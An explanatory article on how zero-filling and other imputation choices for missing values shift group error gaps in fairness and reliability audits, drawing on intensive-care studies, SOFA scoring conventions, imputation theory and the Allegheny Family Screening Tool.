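# Fairness and reliability audits under missing data: how zero-filling and other imputation choices change group error gaps

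## Missing values, group error rates and where the two meet

A fairness audit of a predictive model compares the model's errors across groups of people, such as women and men. A reliability audit checks whether the model's outputs and errors stay stable when its inputs change. Both audits run the model on real records, which have missing values because, for example, nobody ordered a blood test, someone skipped a survey question or a sensor stopped working. Most predictive models need complete inputs, so analysts replace each missing value with a substitute before they train or run the model, a step called imputation. A constant used as the substitute is called a fill value. If one group has more missing values than another, or has them for different reasons, imputation changes that group's records differently and may cause part of the measured difference in error rates.

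The effect can be large enough to change an audit's conclusion. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, found that replacing one simple imputation method with another in intensive-care records reversed which of two ethnic groups had the higher rate of missed patients. Yet researchers often don't report or test how they handle missing data. The same paper cites a review of machine-learning studies in medicine, which found that 65% of the studies mentioned missing data, fewer than 10% reported their assumptions about it, and 24% examined how their handling of it affected their conclusions. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, found that the common fairness toolkits of the time either removed rows or columns with missing values or expected the user to have done so already.

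### Measuring errors by group

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag intensive-care patients at high risk of death, so that they get extra attention. The counts below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Died, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Survived, flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Survived, not flagged | 720 | 405 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 500 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag. It is 20% in group A (20 of 100) and 40% in group B (20 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. It is 20% in group A (180 of 900) and 10% in group B (45 of 450). The selection rate is the share of all people whom the model flags, whether or not they have the outcome. It is 26% in group A (260 of 1,000) and 15% in group B (75 of 500).

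A group error gap is the difference between two groups in one of these error measures. Here, group B's false negative rate is 20 percentage points higher than group A's, but its false positive rate is lower. Which gap matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. When they receive care, as in this hospital, missing a patient is the more serious error.

All three rates depend on the cut-off above which the model flags someone. Jeanselme and colleagues set theirs by assuming that a hospital had capacity to give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. They then counted how many of the patients who went on to die fell outside that 30%.

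The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. It doesn't depend on a cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model can have a high AUC for the whole population and still fail seriously in a subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, cites chest X-ray classifiers that missed disease most often in patients who belonged to several minority groups at once, even where overall AUC exceeded 0.90. That is a reason to report AUC per group, but a group's AUC compares its members only with each other. If filling in missing values lowers every score in group B by the same amount, group B's AUC stays the same, while its false negative rate at a fixed cut-off can rise steeply.

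Most formal fairness criteria require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. The review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* names equal opportunity and equalised odds as the two most common in clinical prediction. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) in every group, and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. A model generally cannot satisfy every criterion at once, so an auditor has to specify which gap they are measuring before asking how a fill changes it.

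### Why values go missing

The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values are missing. The standard classification, which goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976, has three classes. A survey that asks people their weight can illustrate them.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if their absence is unrelated to any of the data, as when respondents skip the weight question by accident. Values are missing at random (MAR) if their absence depends only on observed data. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, gives the example of men who withhold their weight more often than women do, whatever they weigh. Values are missing not at random (MNAR) if their absence depends on unobserved data, including the missing value itself, as when people decline to answer because they are heavy.

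Let $X$ be the full data, $X_{obs}$ the observed part, and $M$ the pattern of missing values. Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if $P(M \mid X) = P(M)$ and missing at random (MAR) if $P(M \mid X) = P(M \mid X_{obs})$. If neither condition holds, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

The word "random" in MAR misleads many readers, because MAR allows one group to have five times as many gaps as another, as long as the analyst knows who belongs to which group and the gaps within each group don't depend on anything unobserved. Whether gaps are MAR also depends on what the analyst knows at the time. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gaps that depend on the outcome. If the outcome is death, the gaps are MAR while researchers build the model, because they know who died, but MNAR when a doctor later uses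 the model on a new patient whose outcome nobody knows yet.

Analysts can test for MCAR by checking whether records with missing values differ from records without them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ran such a test on three datasets (census incomes, criminal recidivism and Titanic passengers) and rejected MCAR in all three. No comparable test separates MAR from MNAR. Suppose 60 of 100 people gave their weight, with an average of 70 kg. The recorded data would be the same whether the other 40 also average 70 kg, which makes the average for all 100 people 70 kg, or they average 85 kg, which makes it 76 kg.

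Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved the general result. Write $y_o$ for the observed values, $y_m$ for the missing ones and $r$ for the pattern of gaps. Any fitted model factors as

$$f(y_o, y_m, r) = f(r)\, f(y_o \mid r)\, f(y_m \mid y_o, r).$$

The observed data provide information only about $f(r)$ and $f(y_o \mid r)$. The last factor, $f(y_m \mid y_o, r)$, describes the missing values and comes entirely from the modeller's assumptions. Replacing it with $f(y_m \mid y_o)$, which is the same for every pattern of missing values, gives a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well but predicts different missing values. An analyst can still make progress by choosing a particular family of models, but the data cannot confirm that the family is right. The analyst has to judge that from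 knowledge of how people collected the data.

### Ways of handling a gap

The common methods differ mainly in how much they use of the rest of the record.

- Complete-case analysis, also called listwise deletion, drops every record that has a missing value.
- Zero-filling writes 0 in place of every missing value.
- Mean, median or mode imputation writes in a typical value from the records that have one, sometimes taken from the person's own group only.
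- Normal-value imputation assumes that a laboratory test nobody ordered would have come back normal.
- Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the person's other values.
- Multiple imputation, often by chained equations (MICE), draws several plausible values for each gap from models of the other variables, then combines the results.
- Carrying the last observation forward repeats the latest reading in a time series until a new one arrives.
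- A missingness indicator is an added yes-or-no input that records whether a value was missing, usually alongside one of the fills above.
- Pattern sub-models need no fill, because the analyst fits a separate model to each combination of available inputs.

### Training, use and audit

Imputation happens at three points. During training, the model fits its weights partly to imputed values. During use, the system fills the gaps in a new person's record before computing a score. During the audit, the auditor fills the gaps in the test set. Different people often choose the methods, years apart, and the methods need not match. For example, according to Tsvetanova and colleagues, the developers of QRISK, a British model that estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, used multiple imputation, while the deployed version fills gaps with the mean or the most common category.

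Because of this, "the model's error" can mean two things. Pipeline error is the error of the system as used, with some inputs missing and filled in. Complete-data error is the error the same model would make if every input had been measured.

In the invented hospital, suppose that group A's records are complete and that 10 of the 20 missed patients in group B had no lactate test (lactate is a blood marker that rises in severe illness). The system filled in a normal value for these 10 patients, but would have flagged them all if it had received their true, high values. Group B's pipeline false negative rate is therefore 40%, while its complete-data rate is 10 of 50, or 20%, the same as group A's. An auditor who fills the test set as the hospital's system does will correctly report a gap of 20 points. That gap is real for the patients, but it comes from the missing tests and the fill rather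 than from a defect in the model's weights. A crude fill can also hide a gap that complete data would show.

Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated what happens when the fills do not match. They generated 100,000 records for building a risk model and another 100,000 for testing it, with two predictors and an outcome that affected 20% of people. They then deleted 10%, 20% or 50% of one predictor's values under several missingness mechanisms and combined different fill methods for development, testing and deployment, in 600 scenarios with 100 repetitions each. They measured the difference between a model's performance under the deployment fill and its apparent performance under the tester's fill. This difference is zero by definition when the two fills are the same, so only the mismatched combinations are informative. Testing with multiple imputation and then deploying with mean imputation, a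 pairing they describe as frequent in published studies, gave biased estimates of performance. The bias depended mainly on how the tester filled the gaps and much less on how the developers did.

Complete-data performance was harder to recover. Multiple imputation that included the outcome recovered it when values were MCAR and when missingness depended on the other predictor, either alone or together with the outcome. When missingness depended on the missing value itself, no method gave an unbiased estimate. An auditor cannot tell from the test set which of these situations holds, so any estimate of complete-data error from an incomplete test set rests on an assumption about the mechanism. A tester can also use the known outcomes to impute missing values, but a deployed system doesn't have them, so an audit that imputes this way evaluates a pipeline that cannot be used in deployment.

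The same researchers also analysed the records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients, 1,208 of whom had no value for a key measure of lung function. They could not calculate performance on complete data because no complete version of these records exists. They did not break down the results of either analysis by group, and their simulation used only simple regression models. The distinction still applies to groups, since an auditor can define either error within each group and then take the difference between groups.

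Pipeline error has a weakness too, because it holds only while the pattern of missing values when the model is used resembles that in the test set. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that introducing a model may prompt staff to collect more complete data. In the invented hospital, requiring a lactate test for every patient would close the error gap without any change to the model.

### Three routes to unequal gaps

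Jeanselme and colleagues reviewed the medical literature and described three ways that patterns of missing data come to differ between groups. They modelled each with two inputs, one that is always recorded and one that may be missing.

Limited access to care is the simplest reason that data are missing more often for some groups. Insurance, education, distance to a hospital and mobility all affect how often people see a doctor, and those who go less often have shorter histories, fewer check-ups and fewer advanced tests on file. In the model, the chance that the second input is missing depends directly on group membership. If nothing else affects that chance, values are missing completely at random within each group and missing at random (MAR) overall.

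Guidelines based on research into one group can also lead to more missing data in another. Studies of cardiovascular disease concentrated on men, although the disease kills one woman in three. Women with heart failure are more likely than men to report fatigue and less likely to report chest pain. Under a guideline that recommends a heart scan for patients with chest pain, more women will therefore go without a scan, even if every doctor follows the guideline and no rule mentions sex. The scan result is again MAR, because whether it is missing depends on the symptom, which is recorded.

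The remaining route, which the paper calls confirmation bias, arises when clinicians order or record a test only if they expect it to show something. General practitioners, for example, are more likely to record the weight of patients who are underweight or overweight. Several studies have found that whether a test is recorded is more closely associated with the outcome than the test's result is. Whether a value is missing then depends on the value itself, or on impressions that nobody wrote down, so the mechanism is MNAR. Groups with different weight distributions will have different patterns of missing values, even if no clinician treats anyone differently because of their group.

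This sorting into MAR and MNAR assumes that the records include each person's group and that no unrecorded factor affects which values are missing. If group labels are missing, values missing because of limited access can also become MNAR. The appropriate fill also depends on why a value is missing. A normal value may be a fair guess when a doctor saw no reason to test a patient, but a poor one when the patient could not get the test.

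### Unequal measurement in intensive care

Intensive-care records are the main source of evidence on unequal measurement. Much of that evidence comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose de-identified records make up the MIMIC research databases. Jeanselme and colleagues studied 36,296 adults in MIMIC III who survived at least 24 hours after admission. They counted test orders on the first day and how many of 67 laboratory tests each patient received.

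| Patients compared | Mean orders, first day | Mean distinct tests, of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Female / male | 5.54 / 6.03 | 40.75 / 40.41 |
| Black / non-Black | 5.24 / 5.86 | 40.94 / 40.52 |
| Publicly / privately insured | 5.67 / 6.11 | 40.46 / 40.75 |
| Dead / alive by day eight | 7.57 / 5.68 | 37.22 / 40.80 |

Women had about 8% fewer test orders than men, Black patients 11% fewer than other patients, and publicly insured patients 7% fewer than privately insured ones. The number of distinct tests hardly differed, and women and Black patients had slightly more of them. A model that uses the latest value of each test, as Jeanselme and colleagues' model did, has a missing input only if nobody ran that test. The groups therefore had almost equally complete inputs, but those with fewer orders were at a disadvantage because their values were older. Patients who died had more orders but fewer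 distinct tests, so they were monitored more closely but had more missing inputs. These are raw averages, and Jeanselme and colleagues caution that differences in illness may explain part of the gaps.

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, counted readings in the first 24 hours for 23,426 MIMIC III patients, adjusting for severity of illness and other demographic factors. All the patients had an arterial line (a catheter for continuous monitoring). White patients had on average 34.2 blood pressure readings, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients 32.4. The difference was wider for temperature, with 11.7 readings for white patients and 9.7 for Black patients. Blood oxygen readings were missing for 2.6 hours of the day in white patients and 3.1 in Black patients. Men had about one more temperature reading than women, but slightly more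 missing vital signs overall. Patients aged 65 and over had more temperature readings than those aged 18 to 30 (12.2 against 9.7), but fewer laboratory tests.

Shi and colleagues found no consistent pattern by race in laboratory testing, and none by insurance in measurement generally. The insurance result does not contradict the MIMIC III order counts, because they compared insured with uninsured patients, and only 261 patients had no insurance.

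They also trained a model on the counts and gaps alone. It predicted death within the next 12 hours with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the clinical values. Gaps this predictive of the outcome are very unlikely to be MCAR.

The differences do not always disadvantage the minority group. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined lactate tests in 15,601 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, which covers 2008 to 2019. After adjustment, Black patients had somewhat higher odds than white patients of a lactate test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34), and Asian and Hispanic patients did not differ clearly from white patients. Among patients with a first-day test, lactate was measured at a 6% lower rate in women than in men, and at a 7% higher rate in privately insured patients than in others. Pradhan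 and colleagues think differences of this size may be too small to matter clinically. Planned admission had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 70%, so groups that differ in how often their admissions are planned can have quite different records even where staff treat similar patients the same way.

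## What a zero does inside a model

When hospitals measure one group less often than another, the effect on error rates depends on what the model receives in place of the missing readings. The simplest substitute is zero. The model treats a filled-in zero exactly like a measured one, and the meaning of a measured zero depends on the scale. *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (Yi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains that zero is appealing for neural networks because zero times any weight is zero, so the missing input seems to drop out of the calculation.

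### The meanings of zero

A linear risk model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

Replacing a true value $x_j$ with 0 changes the score by $-w_jx_j$. The error is large if the weight is large or the true value is far from zero.

Zero is often an impossible value on a raw scale. A blood pressure of 0, for example, means that the heart has stopped. Because low blood pressure signals danger in intensive care, a risk model will probably give blood pressure a negative weight. Filling in 0 for a patient with no reading will then sharply raise the predicted risk. Lactate probably has a positive weight, so filling in 0 for a missing lactate test lowers the predicted risk.

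On many clinical scoring scales, zero means a normal finding, so scoring a missing component as 0 treats the organ as healthy.

Analysts standardise an input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. The average becomes zero, so filling gaps in a standardised column with 0 is the same as mean imputation. Filling them with 0 before standardising has a different effect. Suppose systolic blood pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 20. Filling after standardising gives unmeasured patients a pressure of 120, but filling first and then applying the same mean and standard deviation gives them a standardised value of −6, which is six standard deviations below average.

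A third analyst might fill in the zeros before calculating the mean and standard deviation. If 40% of the values are missing, the mean falls to 72 and the standard deviation rises to about 61. This also affects patients with readings, because the difference between pressures of 120 and 90 shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations to 0.5. All three analysts could truthfully report that they "set missing values to 0".

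One analysis can also combine several conventions. The supplement to *Lactate for checking disparities*, a study of who gets a lactate test, lists the best possible value for missing organ-failure scores, the mean for missing fluid volumes and zero for missing infection codes. Filling a missing infection code with zero treats the patient as not having that infection.

### Organ-failure scores

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score is the best-known clinical example of a zero that means "normal". It rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) introduced the revised version, SOFA-2, in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, using data on 3.3 million patients in nine countries. They mainly filled missing values as normal. They also treated implausible values as missing,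 so an organ with only an implausible reading could be scored as normal.

The convention is also used outside research. *Simulating crisis triage*, a simulation of how hospitals would allocate scarce ventilators, scores any missing component as 0 on the grounds that this is what happens in reality. The commentary *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* welcomes the new score's explicit rules for missing values, including one that lets a missing coma score count as normal.

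Other users of the SOFA score handle missing values differently. Its original developers replaced a single missing value with an average of neighbouring ones, according to *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019). *Observational study of missing SOFA score data frequency in RCTs* (Molinnus, Beulertz and colleagues, 2024) examined 87 clinical trials and found no common method. One option for patients who had died was a fixed score of 24, the worst possible.

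A component score of zero is very different from a raw measurement of zero. The table applies the original SOFA thresholds, as Lambden and colleagues list them, to an invented patient who has no measurements and no breathing support.

| Measurement | Component scored 0 | Raw value set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin (liver) | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine (kidneys) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean arterial pressure (circulation) | 0 | 1 |
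| Blood oxygen ratio (lungs) | 0 | 2 |
| Platelets (clotting) | 0 | 4 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (brain) | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 11 |

The patient scores 0 if the programmer fills the gaps with zeros after converting measurements into points, and 11 if the programmer fills them before. The clearest example is the coma scale, which runs from 3 to 15, with 15 being normal, so a raw 0 is worse than the worst possible result.

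Counting missing components as normal can work well on average. Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*, studied 29,820 intensive-care admissions in Stockholm. On the first day, the liver component was missing for 27.7% of admissions and the clotting component for 14.2%. They scored these components as normal, carried the last value forward on later days, and obtained a first-day AUC of 0.81 for death within 30 days. Multiple imputation gave a lower AUC, probably because many patients without a bilirubin test showed no sign of liver trouble.

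*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used the same convention in an audit of 64,015 admissions in MIMIC-IV. The liver component was missing for 58% of patients, who all received a 0 for it. The AUC for death in intensive care was 0.85 at ages 18 to 44 and 0.72 at 75 and over, and the score predicted too few deaths in the older group. The AUC was also lower for patients whose primary language was not English (0.73, against 0.77 for English speakers). Differences between recorded racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant.

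Ellen and colleagues suggest that long-term illness and reduced physical reserve, which SOFA-2 does not measure, may explain the age difference. Missing tests could also contribute, because a group with more missing components gets lower scores at the same severity. Ellen and colleagues do not describe a second analysis with a different fill, so the size of this effect, if any, is unknown.

A hospital that gives extra attention to patients with high risk scores will overlook a sick patient whose missing tests are filled with zeros that count as normal. The same zeros could help that patient in ventilator triage, where people with a high predicted risk of death may get lower priority.

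### One laboratory test in two groups

In an invented example that isolates the effect of the fill, a fixed rule flags every patient whose laboratory value is at least 2. If everyone had the test, the rule would have a 10% false negative rate and a 20% false positive rate in both groups, A and B. But the value is missing for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Within each group, whether the value is missing is unrelated to the value or the outcome, so the data are missing at random (MAR).

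Among 100 people in group B with the condition, 60 have a value, and the rule misses 6 of them. The other 40 receive a 0, which is below the cut-off, so the rule misses all of them. The false negative rate is 46%. Among 100 people in group B without the condition, the rule flags 12 of the 60 with a value and none of the 40 who receive a 0, for a false positive rate of 12%. The same calculation for group A gives a false negative rate of 19% and a false positive rate of 18%.

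If the fill value is above the cut-off, the rule flags everyone without a test. In group B, it then misses only the 6 measured patients, but its false positives rise to 12 plus 40, or 52%.

| Handling of gaps | False negatives, A | False negatives, B | B minus A | False positives, A | False positives, B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone measured | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
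| Fill of 0 | 19% | 46% | +27 | 18% | 12% | −6 |
| Fill above the cut-off | 9% | 6% | −3 | 28% | 52% | +24 |
| Complete cases only | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Both gaps change sign when the fill value moves from one side of the cut-off to the other. Zero-filling makes the rule appear to under-flag group B, and a high fill value makes it appear to over-flag group B, although the rule and the patients are the same.

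If a share $m$ of a group has no test and the fill is below the cut-off, the group's false negative rate is $m + 0.10(1-m)$ and its false positive rate is $0.20(1-m)$. The two groups' values of $m$ differ by 30 percentage points, so their false negative rates differ by 0.9 × 30 = 27 points and their false positive rates by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points in the other direction. Any fill below the cut-off of 2 gives the same rates, so filling with 1.9 or with a mean below 2 has the same effect as filling with 0. In a model that adds up many inputs, the exact fill value matters because it changes the total.

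Lowering the cut-off would not help the untested patients either. They all have a value of 0, so the rule would flag them only at a cut-off that flags everyone.

Complete-case analysis shows no gap between the groups. This is correct for error on complete data, because whether a test is missing in this example is unrelated to its value or the outcome. But if the hospital's system fills in missing tests with zeros, the result is badly wrong for the pipeline's error, because the audit drops the 40% of group B whose tests are missing, and the system can never flag those patients.

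### Output that drifts with the number of gaps

Most models have many inputs, so one missing value affects only part of the score. In a neural network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Writing 0 for an input removes its term from the sum, so the average output depends on how many terms remain. Yi and colleagues call this the variable sparsity problem.

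The derivation is short in the simplest case, a network that only adds and multiplies. Suppose that a unit has $n$ inputs with mean $\mu_x$ and weights with mean $\mu_w$, and that each input is present with probability $\mu_m$. If presence, weights and values are all independent, the average sum is

$$E[h] = n\,\mu_w\,\mu_x\,\mu_m.$$

Every further layer multiplies this by its own number of inputs and its own mean weight. After $L$ layers, with $n_{i-1}$ inputs to layer $i$,

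$$E[h^L] = \mu_x\,\mu_m \prod_{i=1}^{L} n_{i-1}\,\mu_w^{i}.$$

The average output is therefore proportional to the share of inputs present. If it would be 10 with complete inputs, it is 9 for a group missing 10% of inputs and 6 for a group missing 40%, even if the two groups have identical health. Yi and colleagues extended the result to layers with a constant term. For common non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with 0, they proved only that the average output has a lower bound that depends on $\mu_m$.

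The formula holds only if the data are MCAR, all inputs have the same mean, and the weights are independent with a nonzero mean. Trained networks do not have independent weights, so the formula explains the mechanism but cannot predict the size of the drift in a real system. It also implies that standardising the inputs is a partial remedy, because $\mu_x = 0$ makes the product zero whatever the share of missing values. With ReLU, some drift can remain because sums of fewer terms vary less, so their positive parts are smaller on average.

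Yi and colleagues looked for drift in practice in a film recommender, a model of gene activity in single cells, and a model that predicts death in hospital, trained on a public set of intensive-care records called PhysioNet 2012. For each model, they picked a test case at random, hid some of its inputs at random, and repeated this 50 times for each number of known inputs. In the hospital model, the predicted probability of death rose with the number of examinations left in the record, although the dataset showed no such trend. Illness cannot explain the rise because the patient stayed the same.

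Their correction, sparsity normalisation, rescales the inputs that are present:

$$\text{new input} = \text{old input} \times \frac{K}{\text{number of inputs present}},$$

where $K$ is the average number present in the training data. If $K$ is 30, a patient with 15 values has each of them doubled, and a patient with 45 has each multiplied by two thirds. In the cases where the average output can be calculated exactly, it no longer depends on the share of missing inputs.

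The experiments used network designs from the 2010s, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. On South Korean health-insurance records, normalisation raised the AUC of a zero-filled network by 0.005 to 0.016 for five diseases. Zero-filling with normalisation scored higher than mean imputation and MICE on all five, sometimes by very little. Normalisation also reduced the recommenders' prediction errors in most comparisons. On PhysioNet it removed the drift but left accuracy about the same, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

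Yi and colleagues did not measure group error gaps. Normalisation should reduce a gap that comes purely from drift, but it has drawbacks. It makes the size of a blood-sugar reading, for example, depend on how many other tests the patient had. The number of tests can also carry information about risk, since Shi and colleagues predicted death from measurement counts and gaps alone. Normalisation cannot help in the laboratory example, because a patient without the test has no other value to rescale.

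### Why almost any constant can be optimal in the limit

The drift formula treats the weights as given. A model that trains on zero-filled data can adjust to the zeros, and theorists have asked how far this adjustment can go. Their benchmark is the Bayes-optimal predictor, which makes the smallest possible average error from the information available. With missing data, under squared error, this is

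$$E[Y \mid X_{obs}, M],$$

the average outcome among people with the same observed values and the same pattern of gaps.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, analysed the case where only one input can be missing. Suppose that a record contains exactly the fill value. It may come from a person with a missing value or from a person whose true value happens to equal the fill. Among people with the same other inputs, let $\eta$ be the probability that the value is missing and $p$ the probability that it is present and equal to the fill. The chance that such a record had a gap is

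$$\alpha = \frac{\eta}{\eta + p}.$$

With unlimited data, a flexible model's prediction for this record is a weighted average, with weight $\alpha$ on the average outcome of people whose value is missing and $1-\alpha$ on that of people who truly have the value. The prediction is optimal for people with missing values only if $\alpha = 1$, meaning the model can identify every filled entry. For a continuous input, a true value has zero probability of exactly equalling the fill, so $\alpha$ is 1 for any constant, including 0. A SOFA component has only five possible values, and many measured patients truly score 0, so $\alpha$ is below 1 and the prediction averages the outcomes of both groups.

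Contrary to a common intuition about imputation, an implausible fill can help a model more than a plausible one, because it marks which values were missing instead of hiding them among real ones. Bertsimas and colleagues tested this for categorical inputs on 41 datasets, comparing the most common category as a fill with a separate category for "missing". Filling with the most common category clearly reduced accuracy when they generated the outcomes artificially, but they found no significant difference with real outcomes.

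In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general result. Almost every smooth rule for filling the gaps still allows optimal prediction, for any number of missing inputs and any missingness mechanism, including MNAR.

The proof is easiest to picture with three inputs, so that each person is a point in a room. If one input is set to 0 whenever it is missing, everyone missing it lies on a single flat surface. People with complete records are spread through the room and almost never fall on that surface. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore use one prediction rule on the surface and another elsewhere. Different patterns of missing inputs produce different surfaces, lines or points, which overlap too little to affect average error.

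The result depends on several conditions:

- The inputs are continuous, so a true value almost never coincides with the fill.
- The learning method is universally consistent, which means that with enough data it converges on the best predictor for any distribution.
- The training data are unlimited.
- The fill and the missingness mechanism are the same in training and in use.

Even when all of these conditions hold, an optimal model can have different error rates across groups. In the laboratory example, the test is the only input, so even the best possible model gives everyone without a result the same score. A fixed cut-off then flags either all of them or none. The false negative gap is either +27 or −3 points, as in the table. An optimal model might produce whichever outcome gives higher overall accuracy, but it cannot recover the missing test results.

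### Why linear models fail the conditions

A linear model has one weight per input, so it cannot apply a separate rule to filled records. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) showed that this limitation matters even when the outcome is a linear function of the complete data.

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where both inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. When both are present, the best weight on $x_1$ is 1. When $x_2$ is missing completely at random, its expected value given $x_1$ is $0.8x_1$, so the best prediction is $1.8x_1$. A linear model that fills missing values of $x_2$ with 0 uses the same weight on $x_1$ for every record. The fitted weight falls between 1 and 1.8, which is too high for complete records and too low for incomplete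 ones. Adding a missingness indicator shifts the prediction for incomplete records by a constant but doesn't change the weight.

In general, the best predictor may need a separate linear model for every pattern of missing inputs. With $d$ inputs there can be $2^d$ patterns, which require $2^{d-1}(d+2)$ coefficients in total, or 6,144 for ten inputs.

There are exceptions. In a one-input example, Bertsimas and colleagues showed that mean imputation followed by a linear model is optimal if values are missing completely at random. If instead every value above some threshold is missing, the correct constant to fill in is the average of the values above that threshold, and the mean of the observed values is too low. A flexible model can compensate for the wrong constant, but in their simulation this took many more records.

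In logistic regression, which many clinical risk scores use, filling a gap with an average value can also distort the predicted probability, because the model converts a weighted sum $t$ into a probability with the S-shaped function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Suppose that a patient's observed inputs add up to 2 and that a missing input would add either 2 or −2, with equal chances. The true probability is the average of $\sigma(4)$ and $\sigma(0)$, or 74%. Replacing the missing contribution with its average of 0 gives $\sigma(2)$, or 88%.

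Reyero Lobo, Ayme and colleagues (2024), in *A primer on linear classification with missing data*, proved that retraining cannot fully repair this. With independent, unbounded inputs and MCAR gaps, if a logistic model is exactly right for complete records, no logistic model can be exactly right for records with a gap unless the missing inputs had no effect on the outcome. They also studied linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that assumes inputs are normally distributed within each class. With MCAR gaps, two equally common classes and at least three inputs, a constant fill is optimal for every possible set of class averages only if the inputs are uncorrelated within each class. Medical measurements are usually correlated. These results concern exact optimality, and the loss in a particular application may be small.

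### Small groups are far from the limit

The theorem for flexible models assumes unlimited data and guarantees nothing at any particular sample size. Le Morvan and colleagues warned in 2021 that the best function to apply after a given fill may have sudden jumps and require a very large sample to learn. In their simulations, they trained networks on 100,000 records with 50 inputs each and half the values missing. Under an MNAR mechanism, a network trained on mean-filled data improved markedly when it also received indicators of which values were missing. Those indicators would have been redundant with unlimited data and a fully flexible learner.

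For linear models, the 2020 paper's error bounds favour a separate model for each missing-data pattern only when the number of records is much larger than about $2^d/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Ignoring constants, that is roughly 100 records for 10 inputs, 52,000 for 20 and 36 million for 30.

None of these papers compares groups of people, so any conclusion here about small groups is an inference. Suppose a training set has 20,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B, with ten inputs that go missing independently, 10% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. About 7,000 people in group A have complete records, but only about 12 in group B do. Even so, a complete record is the most common pattern in group B, because the rest of the group is spread over more than a thousand other possible patterns of missing inputs.

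Group A's data help less than the group's size suggests, because about 256 of its members have four or more missing values, compared with about 1,235 in group B. A model trained to minimise average error will mostly fit group A's nearly complete records. It has the least data for the kinds of record typical of group B, so filling in missing values is likely to cause larger errors for those records than the theory for unlimited data suggests.

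More data would not help if values are missing for different reasons in the two groups and the model does not receive group membership. Suppose that doctors skip a test in group A because patients look well, while patients in group B cannot get it. Of those without the test, 5% die in group A and 20% in group B. If both groups have the same number of untested patients, and these patients otherwise look the same to the model, its best prediction for all of them is 12.5%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B at any sample size.

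## When a missing value is recorded as a true zero

In the cases so far, the analyst knew which values were missing before filling them with zeros. Administrative records often already have zeros in place of missing values when the analyst receives them. US government agencies hold medical claims for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but usually not for people with private insurance. Suppose a county's file counts each parent's mental-health appointments in the past year. A parent on Medicaid who had five appointments has a 5 in the file. A privately insured parent has a 0, whether they had five appointments or none.

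Under-reporting means recording missing values as 0 without marking them as missing, so they look the same as true zeros. Analysts cannot add a missingness indicator or fit a separate model to incomplete records, because they don't know which records are incomplete.

### The Allegheny critique

The best-known dispute about under-reporting concerns child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff there have used a risk model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help decide which reports about children to investigate. It scores families from 1 to 20 based on county records, including child welfare, jail and behavioural health records.

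Eubanks (2018), whose book *Automating Inequality* examines the tool, objects that the county has data only on families who use public services. The data omit therapy and addiction treatment that families pay for privately, so poor and working-class families get higher scores and more scrutiny. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis office, told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor", but still thought the data could help protect children. The county denied that the tool unfairly targets poor families. Eubanks interprets the county's statement to mean that using public services raised the score of 55% of families.

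The second version of the tool used less of the disputed data. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that they removed public-benefit records and most behavioural-health fields because the definitions had changed over time, not because of fairness. The behavioural-health fields they kept recorded whether a person had ever used a service and how many days had passed since the last one.

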